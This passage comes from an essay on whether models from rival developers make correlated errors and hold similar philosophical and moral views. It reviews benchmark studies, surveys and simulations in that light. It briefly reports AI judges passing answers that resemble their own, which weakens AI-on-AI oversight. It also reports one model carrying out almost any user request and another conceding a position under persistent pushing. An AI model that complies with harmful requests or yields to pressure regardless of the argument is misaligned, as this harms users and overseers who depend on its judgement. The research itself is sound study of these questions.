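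This is close to a mathematical version of the weak claim, but the calculation holds only for a given starting point. In the model, all the groups begin with the same few observations. Suppose these observations are misleading a fifth of the time, and that each group has an 80 per cent chance of settling on the wrong view when they are misleading and a 5 per cent chance when they are not. Any one group still goes wrong 20 per cent of the time, but all five go wrong together in about 7 per cent of cases, roughly 200 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

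Under the theorem, a society also succeeds if an observer who saw every group's records could identify the better option, even though groups that have settled on the worse one keep choosing it. The theorem supports the pluralist argument's premise that systems reach different conclusions, but someone still has to compare the groups and act on the result.

Hedden and Raghavan add that real platforms deliberately experiment, and that a single shared system can explore enough if a small part of the population ignores its recommendations or enjoys taking risks. This gives some support to pluralists who rely on stubborn people. In a simulation of 200 rounds of hiring, the ensemble hired considerably better people than the separate algorithms did, and an outside observer ended up knowing about as much about who the best candidates were. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that ensembles are always practical,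 because building one may mean repeating the work of every separate decision-maker.

### From hiring to philosophy

In one respect, the case for many systems is stronger in philosophy than in hiring. Two firms cannot employ the same person, so even firms with identical rankings have to try candidates further down the list. Legislatures can all adopt the same answer about machines, so nothing similar forces them to try different ones. Hedden and Raghavan say their theorem gives a strong reason to prefer many algorithms when one person's choice does not restrict another's.

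Market pressure, however, helps less in philosophy than in hiring. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) put a limit on how much welfare a hiring market can lose when firms choose their advice selfishly, and concluded that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. Hedden and Raghavan report that, under this limit, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one selfish firms reach. Firms profit from finding good candidates whom others overlook, so they have a reason to keep the loss small. That motive is much weaker for moral advice, because buyers cannot check its quality.

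The biggest difference is that the designers of a hiring ensemble can find out which sources to trust, because an employer eventually sees how well a new employee works. A plain average was enough in the simulations only because the estimates were equally accurate and their errors were independent. Averaging reduces errors that differ between sources, but it does not reduce an error they all share.

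The designer of an ensemble of philosophical advisers would have no record of whether those who said machines suffer had been right more often than those who denied it. The designer might weight the advisers by their skill at mathematics, which may have little to do with the question, or by how often they agree with the rest, which would penalise the lone dissenter that the weak claim depends on.

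Using the correct answers to weight models' votes may not be enough either, because weighting can do little when the models make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested standard ways of weighting the votes of nine models on tasks with known answers. The methods that gave stable results, including one that used the correct answers to set the weights, closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

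However, an ensemble can report disagreement. If it reported that three of its ten advisers thought a machine could suffer, and gave their reasons, a cautious legislator might include some protections in the bill. But it could instead report only the majority's verdict, which is shorter and easier to act on. A legislator who saw only that verdict would be less likely to discover the dispute than one who had asked two of the advisers separately.

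### Settling too early

The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) used computer simulations to study a similar danger among scientists. He found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results. Each simulated scientist works on the method that currently looks best, and a method produces new evidence only while somebody is using it. If everyone hears about an early run of bad results, everyone may drop a good method at once, and nobody will find out that the results were bad luck. If fewer people hear about them, a few keep using the method. However, the more reliable communities also took longer to reach the right conclusion.

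Research on stomach ulcers went wrong in much this way. In the early twentieth century doctors had some evidence that bacteria caused ulcers and some that excess acid did. In 1954 a prominent specialist published a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and reported no bacteria living in the stomach. Most researchers abandoned the bacterial theory, although the study used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. A Greek doctor who treated ulcers with antibiotics from 1958 could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the theory decades later and received a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

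Stubbornness can protect a community in the same way as patchy communication. In later simulations, scientists who began with very strong opinions did best when they shared all their results, because they did not give up too soon and the evidence eventually persuaded them. But when scientists were both stubborn and poorly informed about one another's work, many communities had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds. Diversity helped when it lasted long enough for both methods to be tested fairly and then ended. There is no general rule that advisers should be kept apart, because the effect of a network depends on the learning problem and the community, as Zollman (2025) concludes in a survey of this research.

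Part of this applies to philosophy. Arguments for a view improve mostly when people work on them, so a neglected view will look weak, and its apparent weakness will seem to justify the neglect. But researchers could eventually see that ulcer patients recovered on antibiotics, and no comparable observation would expose a mistake about machines.

So temporary diversity, which is enough in Zollman's models, may not be enough here. When no result will settle a question, there is a reason to keep a few stubborn people working on the rejected answer indefinitely, even though this makes full agreement on the right answer less likely. A legislature worried about the 21 per cent of cases in which all its advisers are wrong would probably gain more from paying such people than from consulting a sixth model trained on the same text.

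## Do models from different developers make the same mistakes?

Nobody has a verified answer to whether a machine can be harmed, so researchers can't count how often models get that question wrong together, but they can count shared mistakes on exam questions, which have known answers. Those results indicate how much independence to expect between models from rival companies, so they bear on the premise that different systems reach different conclusions.

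Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined over 350 models. They took most of their data from two public leaderboards, which rank models by test score. The leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's Helm leaderboard had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each.

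Two good models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measured how often they gave the same wrong answer. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. The average pair matched 60 per cent of the time. On Hugging Face, the average pair matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 12.7 per cent for random choice. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5 per cent of pairs on Helm matched more often than chance.

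Two models on Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, were almost indistinguishable, so using one to check the other would have been of little use. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87 per cent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

When two models both got a question wrong on Helm, being from the same company made them only about 2 percentage points more likely to give the same wrong answer. Accuracy had a larger effect. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the regression predicts the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of these cases. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, it predicts about 74 per cent. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy adds only about 5 points, less than sharing a company or a basic design. A legislator who picks the two best models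 from rival companies may therefore get less independence than one who picks two mediocre ones.

In the third dataset, which came from hiring, twenty models rated how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs, and the researchers rated a quarter of the combinations by hand. The models' departures from the human ratings were strongly correlated, with a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair from different companies, though such ratings are partly a matter of taste. In a simulation, 20 firms each ranked the applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been unrelated, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none, no doubt partly because some were unsuitable.

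In another simulation, however, firms hired the best people when they all used the latest models, which were more alike than randomly chosen models but also more accurate. People have good reasons to choose advisers whose errors overlap, even when they know about the overlap.

### When one model marks another's work

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted a measure of similarity that did not simply rise with accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions, so raw agreement makes good models look more alike than they are. Their measure, called CAPA, is

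(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies, which spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models are each right 80 per cent of the time on questions with four options. Both will be right on 64 per cent of questions by chance and will give the same wrong answer on another 1.3 per cent, so the expected agreement is 65.3 per cent. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, their score is 14.7/34.7, or about 0.42. Independent models score 0 and identical ones 1. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so that two models wavering between the same two answers do not count as completely opposed.

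Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The researchers did not think question difficulty explained this trend, because similarity rose only slightly on harder questions.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' free-form answers as right or wrong, without an answer key. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67 per cent of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test with an answer key, at 51 per cent to the smaller Qwen model's 41 per cent. All nine judges favoured models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for how accurate those models were (the remaining correlations ranged from 0.35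 to 0.65).

Kim and colleagues found in their data that a model acting as a judge passes a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, so it overrates models weaker than itself. It also underrates stronger models, because it marks them wrong on questions that they got right and it got wrong. This is a problem for the hope that AI systems will correct one another. If developers used today's models to filter later models' philosophical answers, a new model that correctly concluded that machines can suffer might get low marks for it.

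Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, and the stronger models improved most on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. The experiments do not establish that similarity between models causes any of the effects they measured, because nobody yet knows how to make a model less like the others without also making it worse.

### How the baseline changes the verdict

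Whether 60 per cent is a lot depends on the baseline. Random guessing is a fair baseline only if all wrong options are equally attractive, but people who write exams include tempting ones on purpose. Suppose that two unrelated models, when wrong, each choose the tempting option three quarters of the time and split the rest evenly between the other two wrong options. When both are wrong, they will give the same answer 59 per cent of the time, almost exactly the average on Helm.

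Differences in question difficulty can similarly make independent errors look as if they have a common cause. Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 questions right, and they both miss the same 25. If their errors were independent and every question were equally hard, they would both miss only about 16. But suppose 50 of the questions are easy, and each model fails 10 per cent of them, while the other 50 are hard, and each fails 70 per cent. Independent models would then both miss 0.5 easy questions and 24.5 hard ones on average, for a total of 25, so difficulty alone could explain the excess.

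*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) makes this correction on the same two leaderboards. It uses a method from exam research to estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability from the results. After allowing for difficulty, the excess agreement shrank greatly, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Nikhil Garg also worked on the study that produced the 60 per cent figure.

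This is weaker evidence for pluralism than it first appears, because the method estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If nearly every model in the sample fails a question, the method classes the question as hard, so the shared failure adds little to the excess correlation. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training data, they found almost no excess correlation. The correlation among these models emerged as the researchers added models from other companies, some of which correctly answered questions that OpenAI's models had failed. The method is therefore least able to detect a shared error when nearly every model makes it. If every model on the market denied that machines could be harmed, there would be no dissenting model to show that the denial was a shared habit.

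Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They recommend that researchers decide on theoretical grounds which kinds of agreement to expect, try several reasonable baselines, and investigate any differences in the results. Using this approach, they could not determine whether Helm's models showed monoculture, because the models may be too alike. They did find some monoculture on Hugging Face, where the models fell into two clusters that seemed to reflect who had built them. Specialisation in different subjects did not explain the split.

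I think the right baseline depends on what one wants to know.

Someone who suspects that one company copied another's model should account for question difficulty, since unrelated models also get the same hard questions wrong. For a legislator with two advisers, shared errors make the second adviser less useful by the same amount, whatever their cause. In the example of the 100 questions, the second adviser is right on only 15 of the 40 questions that the first gets wrong, whereas an adviser with independent errors would be right on 24.

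A question can also be difficult because it requires a calculation with many steps, or because the books and websites that all the models learned from repeat the same myth. Correcting for difficulty removes both kinds of shared mistake from the count. As with Condorcet's theorem, the models then look independent, although the myth still misleads them.

The multiple-choice format can also distort the results. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern followed the letters when Ali rearranged the options, and it depended on one small model.

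In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tested 50 models on six prediction tasks of the kind used to make decisions about individuals, and varied the wording of the instructions. The models were clearly similar, but it was rare for all of them to reject the same person. Even a single model gave somewhat different predictions when the wording changed. This is encouraging for the weak claim, which needs only one model to dissent.

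### Tests on the models of 2026

Most of the models on those leaderboards are now out of date, but newer ones also share mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, gave ten sets of test questions to 38 models, including GPT-5.6 and a version of Grok. To account for tempting wrong answers, they used the other 36 models to estimate how attractive those answers were for each pair. The pairs still shared wrong answers more than this baseline predicted, by about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Hard questions may explain some of this excess, because the baseline used each model's overall error rate.

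Tieman and Markou also compared the models' answers to open-ended prompts. Pairs whose answers differed most in meaning shared as many errors on the tests as pairs whose answers differed least. Two advisers may therefore sound quite different in conversation and still fail on the same questions. Pairs did share more errors when their text was put together in similar ways, which the researchers measured by how much one model's text helped a program to compress the other's. The excess of shared errors was 0.17 for the pairs most alike in this respect and still 0.09 for the least alike.

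Hossain and colleagues, who reported the correlations of 0.56 and 0.60 cited earlier, asked models to pick the better of two responses. On one test, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Errors were practically no more independent among leading models from different companies, which had an average error correlation of 0.42, than among three of Google's Gemini models, which had one of 0.40.

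Adjusting for difficulty made almost no difference on that test and only a small difference on the other. This partly answers the objection about baselines, but Hossain and colleagues estimated difficulty from small open-weight models, which may be a poor guide to what is hard for the leading models.

The same small models' errors were almost uncorrelated with those of the leading models (0.07), and adding five of them to a panel of six leading models raised the effective number of opinions from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, where guessing would be right half the time. The mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone, at 91.5 against 93.3 per cent. Such models may be worth adding for the weak claim even where they don't help the strong one.

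Tests of legal knowledge are closer to the legislator's work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model answered 90.5 per cent correctly and the worst 57.7 per cent. The models did much worse on another 737 questions that required written answers. None scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness, and only about half of the legal rules they cited were the correct ones. Most measurements of shared error come from multiple-choice tests, so they may miss many of the mistakes that models make when they write advice.

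In *ClinEdge* (2026), a set of medical cases, most of the seven systems tested chose the same wrong option on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases. All seven missed a second fracture on a hip X-ray, and no system expressed doubt about any case it failed. Neither disagreement nor hesitation would have warned a doctor who consulted all seven about the hip. These were edge cases chosen for their difficulty, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary practice.

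Other tests generally find some overlap in models' errors, but the amount varies. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were wrong together more often than chance would predict on every dataset. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors in three older models' forecasts had an average correlation of 0.77. On 500 practical calculations in *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), the correlations between five models' results ranged from 0.38 to 0.65, so a second model would have caught a fair number of the first one's mistakes.

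### From exam questions to philosophy

These results justify some suspicion when models agree on philosophical questions. If the legislator gets the same answer from five leading models built by five companies, that nobody can harm a machine, the number of companies is weak evidence that the models reached it independently. People put moral questions to the same kinds of models that make mistakes together on exam questions and medical cases, and there is no obvious reason why their errors should become independent when the subject changes. The doubts about AI judges also apply, since a judge has even less evidence to use when there are no facts to check.

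These figures do not carry over to philosophy. If a question has only two possible answers, two models that both get it wrong must agree, so a 60 per cent rate of agreement between wrong models is meaningless, and only how often both are wrong matters. Open-ended questions allow many more wrong answers than an exam does. It is also unclear whether the link between accuracy and shared error would hold, because nobody has a score for accuracy in philosophy to rank models by.

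An exam can separate shared mistakes from shared knowledge only if its answer key is right. If the key is wrong on 5 questions out of 100, two models that answer those questions correctly will appear to share five mistakes. Hossain and colleagues tested how much such errors affected their results by reversing up to 10 per cent of the correct answers at random. The average correlation among their open-weight models rose only from 0.21 to 0.23, though the effect could be larger for models that make few errors.

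Philosophical questions have no answer key. Every leading model would presumably say that it is wrong to torture a crab for fun, and they probably agree because the reasons are good. If they also agreed that nobody can harm a machine, that might be because the reasons are good, or because they all learned from people who had never taken the possibility seriously. The tests on exam questions are a reason to give such agreement less weight, but they cannot show whether the answer is mistaken.

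Dissent among models is also harder to use on philosophical questions, because the answers can't be looked up. If only one model out of 15 gets a point of Colombian law right, a lawyer can read the statute to find out which one. If only one out of 15 answers that machines can suffer, a legislator can only ask for its reasons and try to judge them.

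## Do rival models hold the same philosophical and moral views?

Checking whether models give the same philosophical answers is easier than checking whether they make the same mistakes, because it doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. The comparison still requires a human baseline, and the best one for philosophy is the 2020 PhilPapers survey, in which David Bourget and David Chalmers collected the positions of 1,785 philosophers on 100 questions.

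The philosophers disagreed about most things. About 59 per cent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if earlier causes determine everything they do. About 52 per cent favoured physicalism, the view that the mind is entirely physical. About 48 per cent thought it permissible to eat meat, and most of the others favoured vegetarianism or veganism. On the question closest to the law on digital minds, about 3 per cent thought that some current AI systems were conscious, and about 39 per cent thought that some future ones would be.

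At that rate, a legislator who consulted five philosophers picked at random would have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one who thought future AI systems could be conscious. If five AI advisers varied as much as philosophers do, we could fairly safely assume that different systems would reach different conclusions on this question. The survey understates how much people disagree, since it largely covered philosophers who publish in English.

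David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, gave the survey to various AI models. According to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, most of them often agreed with one another on questions that divide philosophers. Freeborn described this as a tendency to "compress the disagreement space", and found it surprising because companies market models such as Claude and Grok as ideologically different. The models tended to favour vegetarianism or veganism. Their answers also resembled views common among effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources, and "Bayesian rationalists", who treat beliefs as probabilities to update on evidence.

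In one informal 2025 trial posted online, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Grok-2 all endorsed compatibilism, physicalism and moral realism (the view that there are moral facts). All five would also divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. Five randomly chosen philosophers would all endorse compatibilism only about 7 per cent of the time, and physicalism about 4 per cent.

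However, these are also the most popular answers among philosophers. Five students who had read the survey results and always gave the most common answer would agree on everything without making a shared mistake. Their agreement would still be a problem for the legislator, who would not hear the views of the 48 per cent of philosophers who don't favour physicalism.

Popularity among philosophers doesn't explain all of the agreement. In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box that visibly contains a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Philosophers in the survey preferred taking both boxes, by 39 per cent to 31. Four of the five models in the 2025 trial took one box. In a 2026 trial that put each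 question to each model five times, the strongest Claude and GPT models took one box every time.

The five models of 2025 did give different answers about eating animals, which is also a question about who can be wronged. GPT-4o's answer was veganism and Claude's was vegetarianism, while Gemini and Grok answered that eating meat was permissible. Philosophers divide in roughly the same way, and the pluralist's argument depends on this kind of disagreement.

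The 2026 trial also found that models accepted the "hard problem" of consciousness more often than philosophers did, by 90 per cent to 62 per cent. This is the problem of why brain activity comes with any feeling, which a full account of what the brain does might not explain. Accepting it makes it harder to defend a confident denial that machines can suffer, because a full account of how a machine works might also leave open whether it feels anything. However, someone can accept the problem without believing that machines can suffer.

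### Speaking for other philosophers

A model's stated view is the answer it gives when asked for its own position, and its simulated view is the answer it gives when asked to speak for another person. Shi and Haupt (2026) tested simulated views in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*. They gave models the professional profiles of 277 real philosophers, including specialism and place of doctorate, and asked how each philosopher would answer the survey. They tested six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a retrained version of one of the six.

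On a scale from 0 (rejecting a view) to 1 (accepting it), the real philosophers' answers to a typical question had a variance of 0.062. The simulated answers had variances between 0.026 and 0.043, so the real philosophers' variance was 1.4 to 2.4 times as large.

Even an excellent forecaster would lose some of this variety. Suppose ten ethicists have identical profiles and six of them are moral realists. The best guess about each one is "realist", and a forecaster who gives that answer all ten times will be right six times but show no variety. Shi and Haupt switched off the randomness in the models' answers, so each model returned something like its best guess.

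This does not so easily explain another of Shi and Haupt's findings, that the models linked philosophers' specialisms to particular views even where neither the 277 philosophers nor the full survey showed such a link. The models seem to have relied on stereotypes of what a specialist must think. Shi and Haupt also retrained a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, to prefer answers philosophers had actually given. It became better at reproducing which views go together, but its variance fell from 0.042 to 0.028.

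None of this measures the models' own answers, but it matters to the pluralist argument because a conscientious legislator might ask a single assistant to play several critics of a bill. The simulated critics would probably resemble one another more than real critics do, especially if they were specialists in the same field. Mill's advice to hear opposing arguments from people who believe them also applies here.

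### Everyday moral choices

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports figures on moral agreement. The researchers had GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 write possible responses to 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, each expressing one of ten basic values, such as benevolence, security, tradition or power. In one scenario, a separated mother objects that her former partner is taking their three-year-old to his new girlfriend's house without consulting her. The options include insisting on her position as a parent, proposing a meeting to revisit their agreement, and reminding him of family traditions.

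Ten models, five American and five Chinese, answered 15,000 such questions. Huang and colleagues counted how often each model chose each value and compared the resulting profiles. Every pair of models had a correlation between 0.99 and 1.00. Among 47 Americans who answered about 107 questions each, the correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

The contrast is less dramatic than it looks, for two reasons. One is that a profile consists of only ten averages, which don't show the choices made in individual dilemmas. Two advisers who face 100 choices between honesty and kindness could have identical profiles yet disagree about every case, if one chose honesty in the odd-numbered cases and kindness in the even-numbered ones and the other did the reverse. Averages can hide a lot of disagreement in practice too. The 47 people differed widely among themselves, yet their average profile also had a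 correlation of 0.99 with that of the models.

The human profiles are also much noisier. If someone would choose a given value 10 per cent of the time, an estimate from 107 answers could easily fall anywhere between 4 and 16 per cent. Most of the models answered 75,000 queries each, so their error would be less than half a percentage point. When a question came up twice, people chose the same option only 69 per cent of the time. Finally, the human range gives the extremes of 1,081 pairs, while there were only 45 pairs of models. Noise could account for much of the spread between people, though probably not all of it.

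So the study is good evidence that models from rival companies in two countries put the same broad values first, but it doesn't show that they would give the separated mother the same advice.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of people and AI models on 500 short moral cases. In most of the cases where the format allowed it, the people and models were also asked for reasons from a fixed list. On these ordinary moral questions, the leading models were only slightly more uniform than people. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with one another on the verdict 91 per cent of the time on average, compared with 88 per cent for the human judges.

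The models' reasons were much more uniform than people's. When judging everyday wrongdoing, people and models could pick several principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth or keeping promises. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two judges as the number of principles both had picked, divided by the number that at least one had picked. The average overlap was 69 per cent among the three leading models and 42 per cent among people. For cases about excuses for not doing one's duty, it was 48 per cent among the models and 27 per cent among people.

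In one of those cases, someone asks whether a driver is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth, and the driver replies, "No because I stole this car." The judges and models all rejected the excuse. Two of the three human judges called it irrelevant, since a thief owes the toll like anyone else, but every model classified it as morally wrong. In another case, a seller expected a customer to recommend him because he had sold the customer a nice truck. All the human judges thought this was reasonable, but all three leading models disagreed.

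Even when advisers reach the right verdict, sharing the same reasons can make mistakes harder to correct. Popper's kind of criticism works by finding the weak point in a reason, and advisers who rely on the same reason are likely to miss the same weak point. If five advisers all assessed the law on digital minds by asking only whether machines can feel pain, they might all fail to ask whether people had made promises to the machines.

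Machidon and colleagues used only five human judges, all from similar Central European backgrounds. A more varied group would probably have disagreed more, which would make the models look even more uniform than the judges. The four smaller open models overlapped less in their reasons than the three leading models did, at 57 per cent for everyday wrongdoing and 30 per cent for excuses, even though all four belong to or derive from Google's Gemma family and the leading models come from three rival companies. Separate ownership was therefore a poor guide to independence, as it was for errors on exam questions.

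### When people are divided

Agreement between models on easy cases is harmless and probably often correct, but the pluralist needs models to differ when people do. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they do, using 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. For each dilemma, it compares the share of commenters who found the behaviour acceptable with how often a model did, when asked as many times as there were human judgments.

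The shares were close when nearly all the commenters agreed. When the commenters were almost evenly split, the GPT models' share was off by about 34 percentage points on average. In these cases, even the best models often gave the same verdict over and over, usually that the behaviour was acceptable.

Russo and colleagues also drew answers from a mixed panel of several companies' models, a fairly direct test of whether rival models together restore the range of human opinion. The panel helped, but most of the gap between models and people remained. Its average error was 22 points across all the dilemmas, compared with 25 for the best single models, and about 30 on the most divisive dilemmas.

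The models' explanations also drew on fewer values than people's did. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that people and models mentioned into 60 groups. The models' ten most frequent values made up 82 per cent of their mentions, while people's top ten made up 35 per cent. Nine of the ten were the same for both, so the models had mostly learned which considerations people raise most often, but they repeated them far more than people do. Autonomy alone accounted for 22 per cent of the models' mentions and under 6 per cent of people's.

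This compares a large crowd of commenters with ten models. One person who wrote thousands of comments would also return to a few favourite values, so the result does not show that a model has a narrower moral outlook than an individual. But a crowd is the relevant comparison if many people who used to ask different friends now ask one of a few assistants.

The models' legal judgments show a similar pattern, and they are closer to the legislator's work. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models 25 questions about what is legally reasonable, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home and how many days a government may detain an immigrant before removal. They compared the answers with those of people from a group of 500. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but varied less, and models sometimes treated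 a flexible standard as a fixed rule.

Patel and colleagues also found that the models' answers tended to favour governments and corporations more than people's answers did. They describe these results as suggestive and call for more research. If the tendency is real, it is a bigger problem for pluralism than uniformity alone, because consulting another model would not balance it. The companies that sell the machines in the example would benefit from a law without protections, and a legislator who consulted several models might get answers that all favoured those companies.

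### Where rival models differ

Other tests have found large differences between models. In 2026, The Economist gave 25 of them the World Values Survey, which researchers have used since 1981 to compare moral beliefs in about 100 countries. The survey places each respondent on two scales, one running from traditional and religious to secular, and the other from a concern with survival and basic needs to a concern with self-expression.

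The models' views differed surprisingly widely, and the company that made a model was a weak predictor of its views. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 held nearly the same views, although one came from San Francisco and the other from Hangzhou. DeepSeek's R1 and V4 Flash were at opposite ends of the models' range from secular to traditional. Grok stood apart from the rest as more traditional.

Yet most of the models were in the secular, self-expressive corner of the map, far from the populations of most countries. Their differences from one another look small next to the variation among humans, and offer little reassurance against an error common to secular, individualistic societies.

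Grok is a useful test case because its maker has promoted it as an alternative to "woke" AI. Dolan (2025), in *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite "anti-woke" branding*, reports that Manny Rayner of the University of South Australia gave Grok-4, GPT-5, Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek ten polarising statements on topics such as climate change, the age of the Earth and Donald Trump's honesty. All five reached the same conclusion on nine statements. They disagreed on how readily life arises on planets like Earth, which scientists have not settled.

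This is weak evidence about moral views. The statements came in five contradictory pairs, so a model that rejected one of a pair would normally accept the other, and the ten results amount to about five independent ones. Nearly all the statements concerned facts with strong evidence behind them. Rayner also told each model to act as an "evidence-focused assistant", which would push any competent model towards the same answers. The experiment shows that a model's answers can differ from what its company's branding suggests, but a model could accept climate science and still have unusual moral views.

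Grok appears to differ from rival models in what it is willing to do. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports on Philosophy Bench, Benedict Brady's set of 100 ethical dilemmas, such as a sales executive demanding confidential customer data before a deadline. Claude would refuse a task rather than lie, while Grok carried out almost anything a user asked for. *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* reports that 22 models from five companies, when asked how they would want to be modified, all rejected clearly harmful changes, such as becoming deceptive or hostile. Their preferences about other changes differed sharply by company. On a correlation measuring how strongly a model preferred changes towards good behaviour, Anthropic's models scored 0.62 to 0.72, while Grok 4.1 scored 0.04, which was indistinguishable from zero.

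Anthropic also studied how models respond to scenarios that force a choice between two values. Claude models gave more weight than others to ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, OpenAI's models tended to favour efficiency, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok more often stressed emotional depth and authentic connection. These patterns come from the scenarios on which the models disagreed most, so they don't show how often models disagree.

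These results are consistent with the near-perfect correlations, because models can put the same values first on average and still disagree in hard cases. The results support the premise that models reach different conclusions. But most of the differences concern what an assistant should do for its user, such as whether to lie or hand over data, and assistants that disagree about those things could still give the legislator the same answer about machines.

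### How stable is a model's view?

All these comparisons assume that a model has a view to compare. In the 2025 trial of the PhilPapers questions, GPT-4o said it would push a man off a footbridge to save five people from a trolley. In the 2026 trial, no model, including GPT-4o, said it would push him in any of its five runs. The 2025 trial asked only once, and asked how the model would answer "if you had opinions", so the wording or chance could explain the change. A single answer is weak evidence that models disagree, because the same model might answer differently if asked again.

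The language of a question can affect the answer more than the choice of model does. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu put 260 items from the World Values Survey to GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered by language more than by model. Two legislators who used the same model in different languages might therefore see more disagreement than one legislator who consulted two rival models in English.

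Huang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They gave their ten models a standard values questionnaire in English and then in Chinese, and each model's two profiles correlated at 0.95 or higher. But they again compared ten averaged scores, while Han and Liu compared answers to individual questions, so differences on particular questions could have cancelled out.

The values that models claimed on the same questionnaire also correlated only weakly, at about 0.3, with the values they acted on in the Reddit scenarios. The correlation for people was only slightly higher, at about 0.4. A model might therefore say in a survey that it cares about all sentient beings and still recommend a bill that ignores them. Tests of the advice that models give are more informative for the pluralist argument than tests of the principles they claim to hold.

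Freeborn warns against calling the models' answers beliefs, partly because models often play a role that the prompt suggests and may change their answers under pressure. One user reported that GPT-5 defended moral realism while Claude Opus 4.1 rejected it. The user then pasted each model's replies to the other until Opus conceded. The user can't tell from one exchange whether Opus conceded to a better argument or would have conceded to anyone who kept pushing.

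This flexibility also gives the pluralist some hope, because a model can produce a wider range of views than it usually does. Russo and colleagues told models to reason from sets of values drawn from those people tend to raise on each topic. This improved the match between the models' judgments and the human distribution by 64 per cent, but increased the diversity of the values they expressed by only 13 per cent. However, Huang and colleagues found that models were slightly worse at choosing the action that fits a value when told to act as someone who holds it than when asked to identify that action.

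But users get the other views only if someone asks for them. A legislator who already suspects that the usual answer about machines is wrong can tell an assistant to argue the opposite, or to answer as a Buddhist or an animal-rights lawyer would, but one without that suspicion will just read the default reply. Freeborn's survey is informative about the second case, despite the doubts about belief, because it records the positions models express in the kind of conversation most users have with them.

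## Are open-ended answers from different models growing more alike?

A legislator preparing a bill on digital minds would usually ask an assistant what the bill should cover, rather than give it a multiple-choice question. Two replies of several paragraphs can differ in countless ways. Researchers who want to know whether models answer alike therefore need a measure of how similar two texts are, and their conclusions depend heavily on which measure they choose.

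Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, reported that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. They collected 26,000 requests that people had sent to a chatbot, each with many possible good answers. They then tested more than 70 models on a sample of 100, giving each model every request 50 times.

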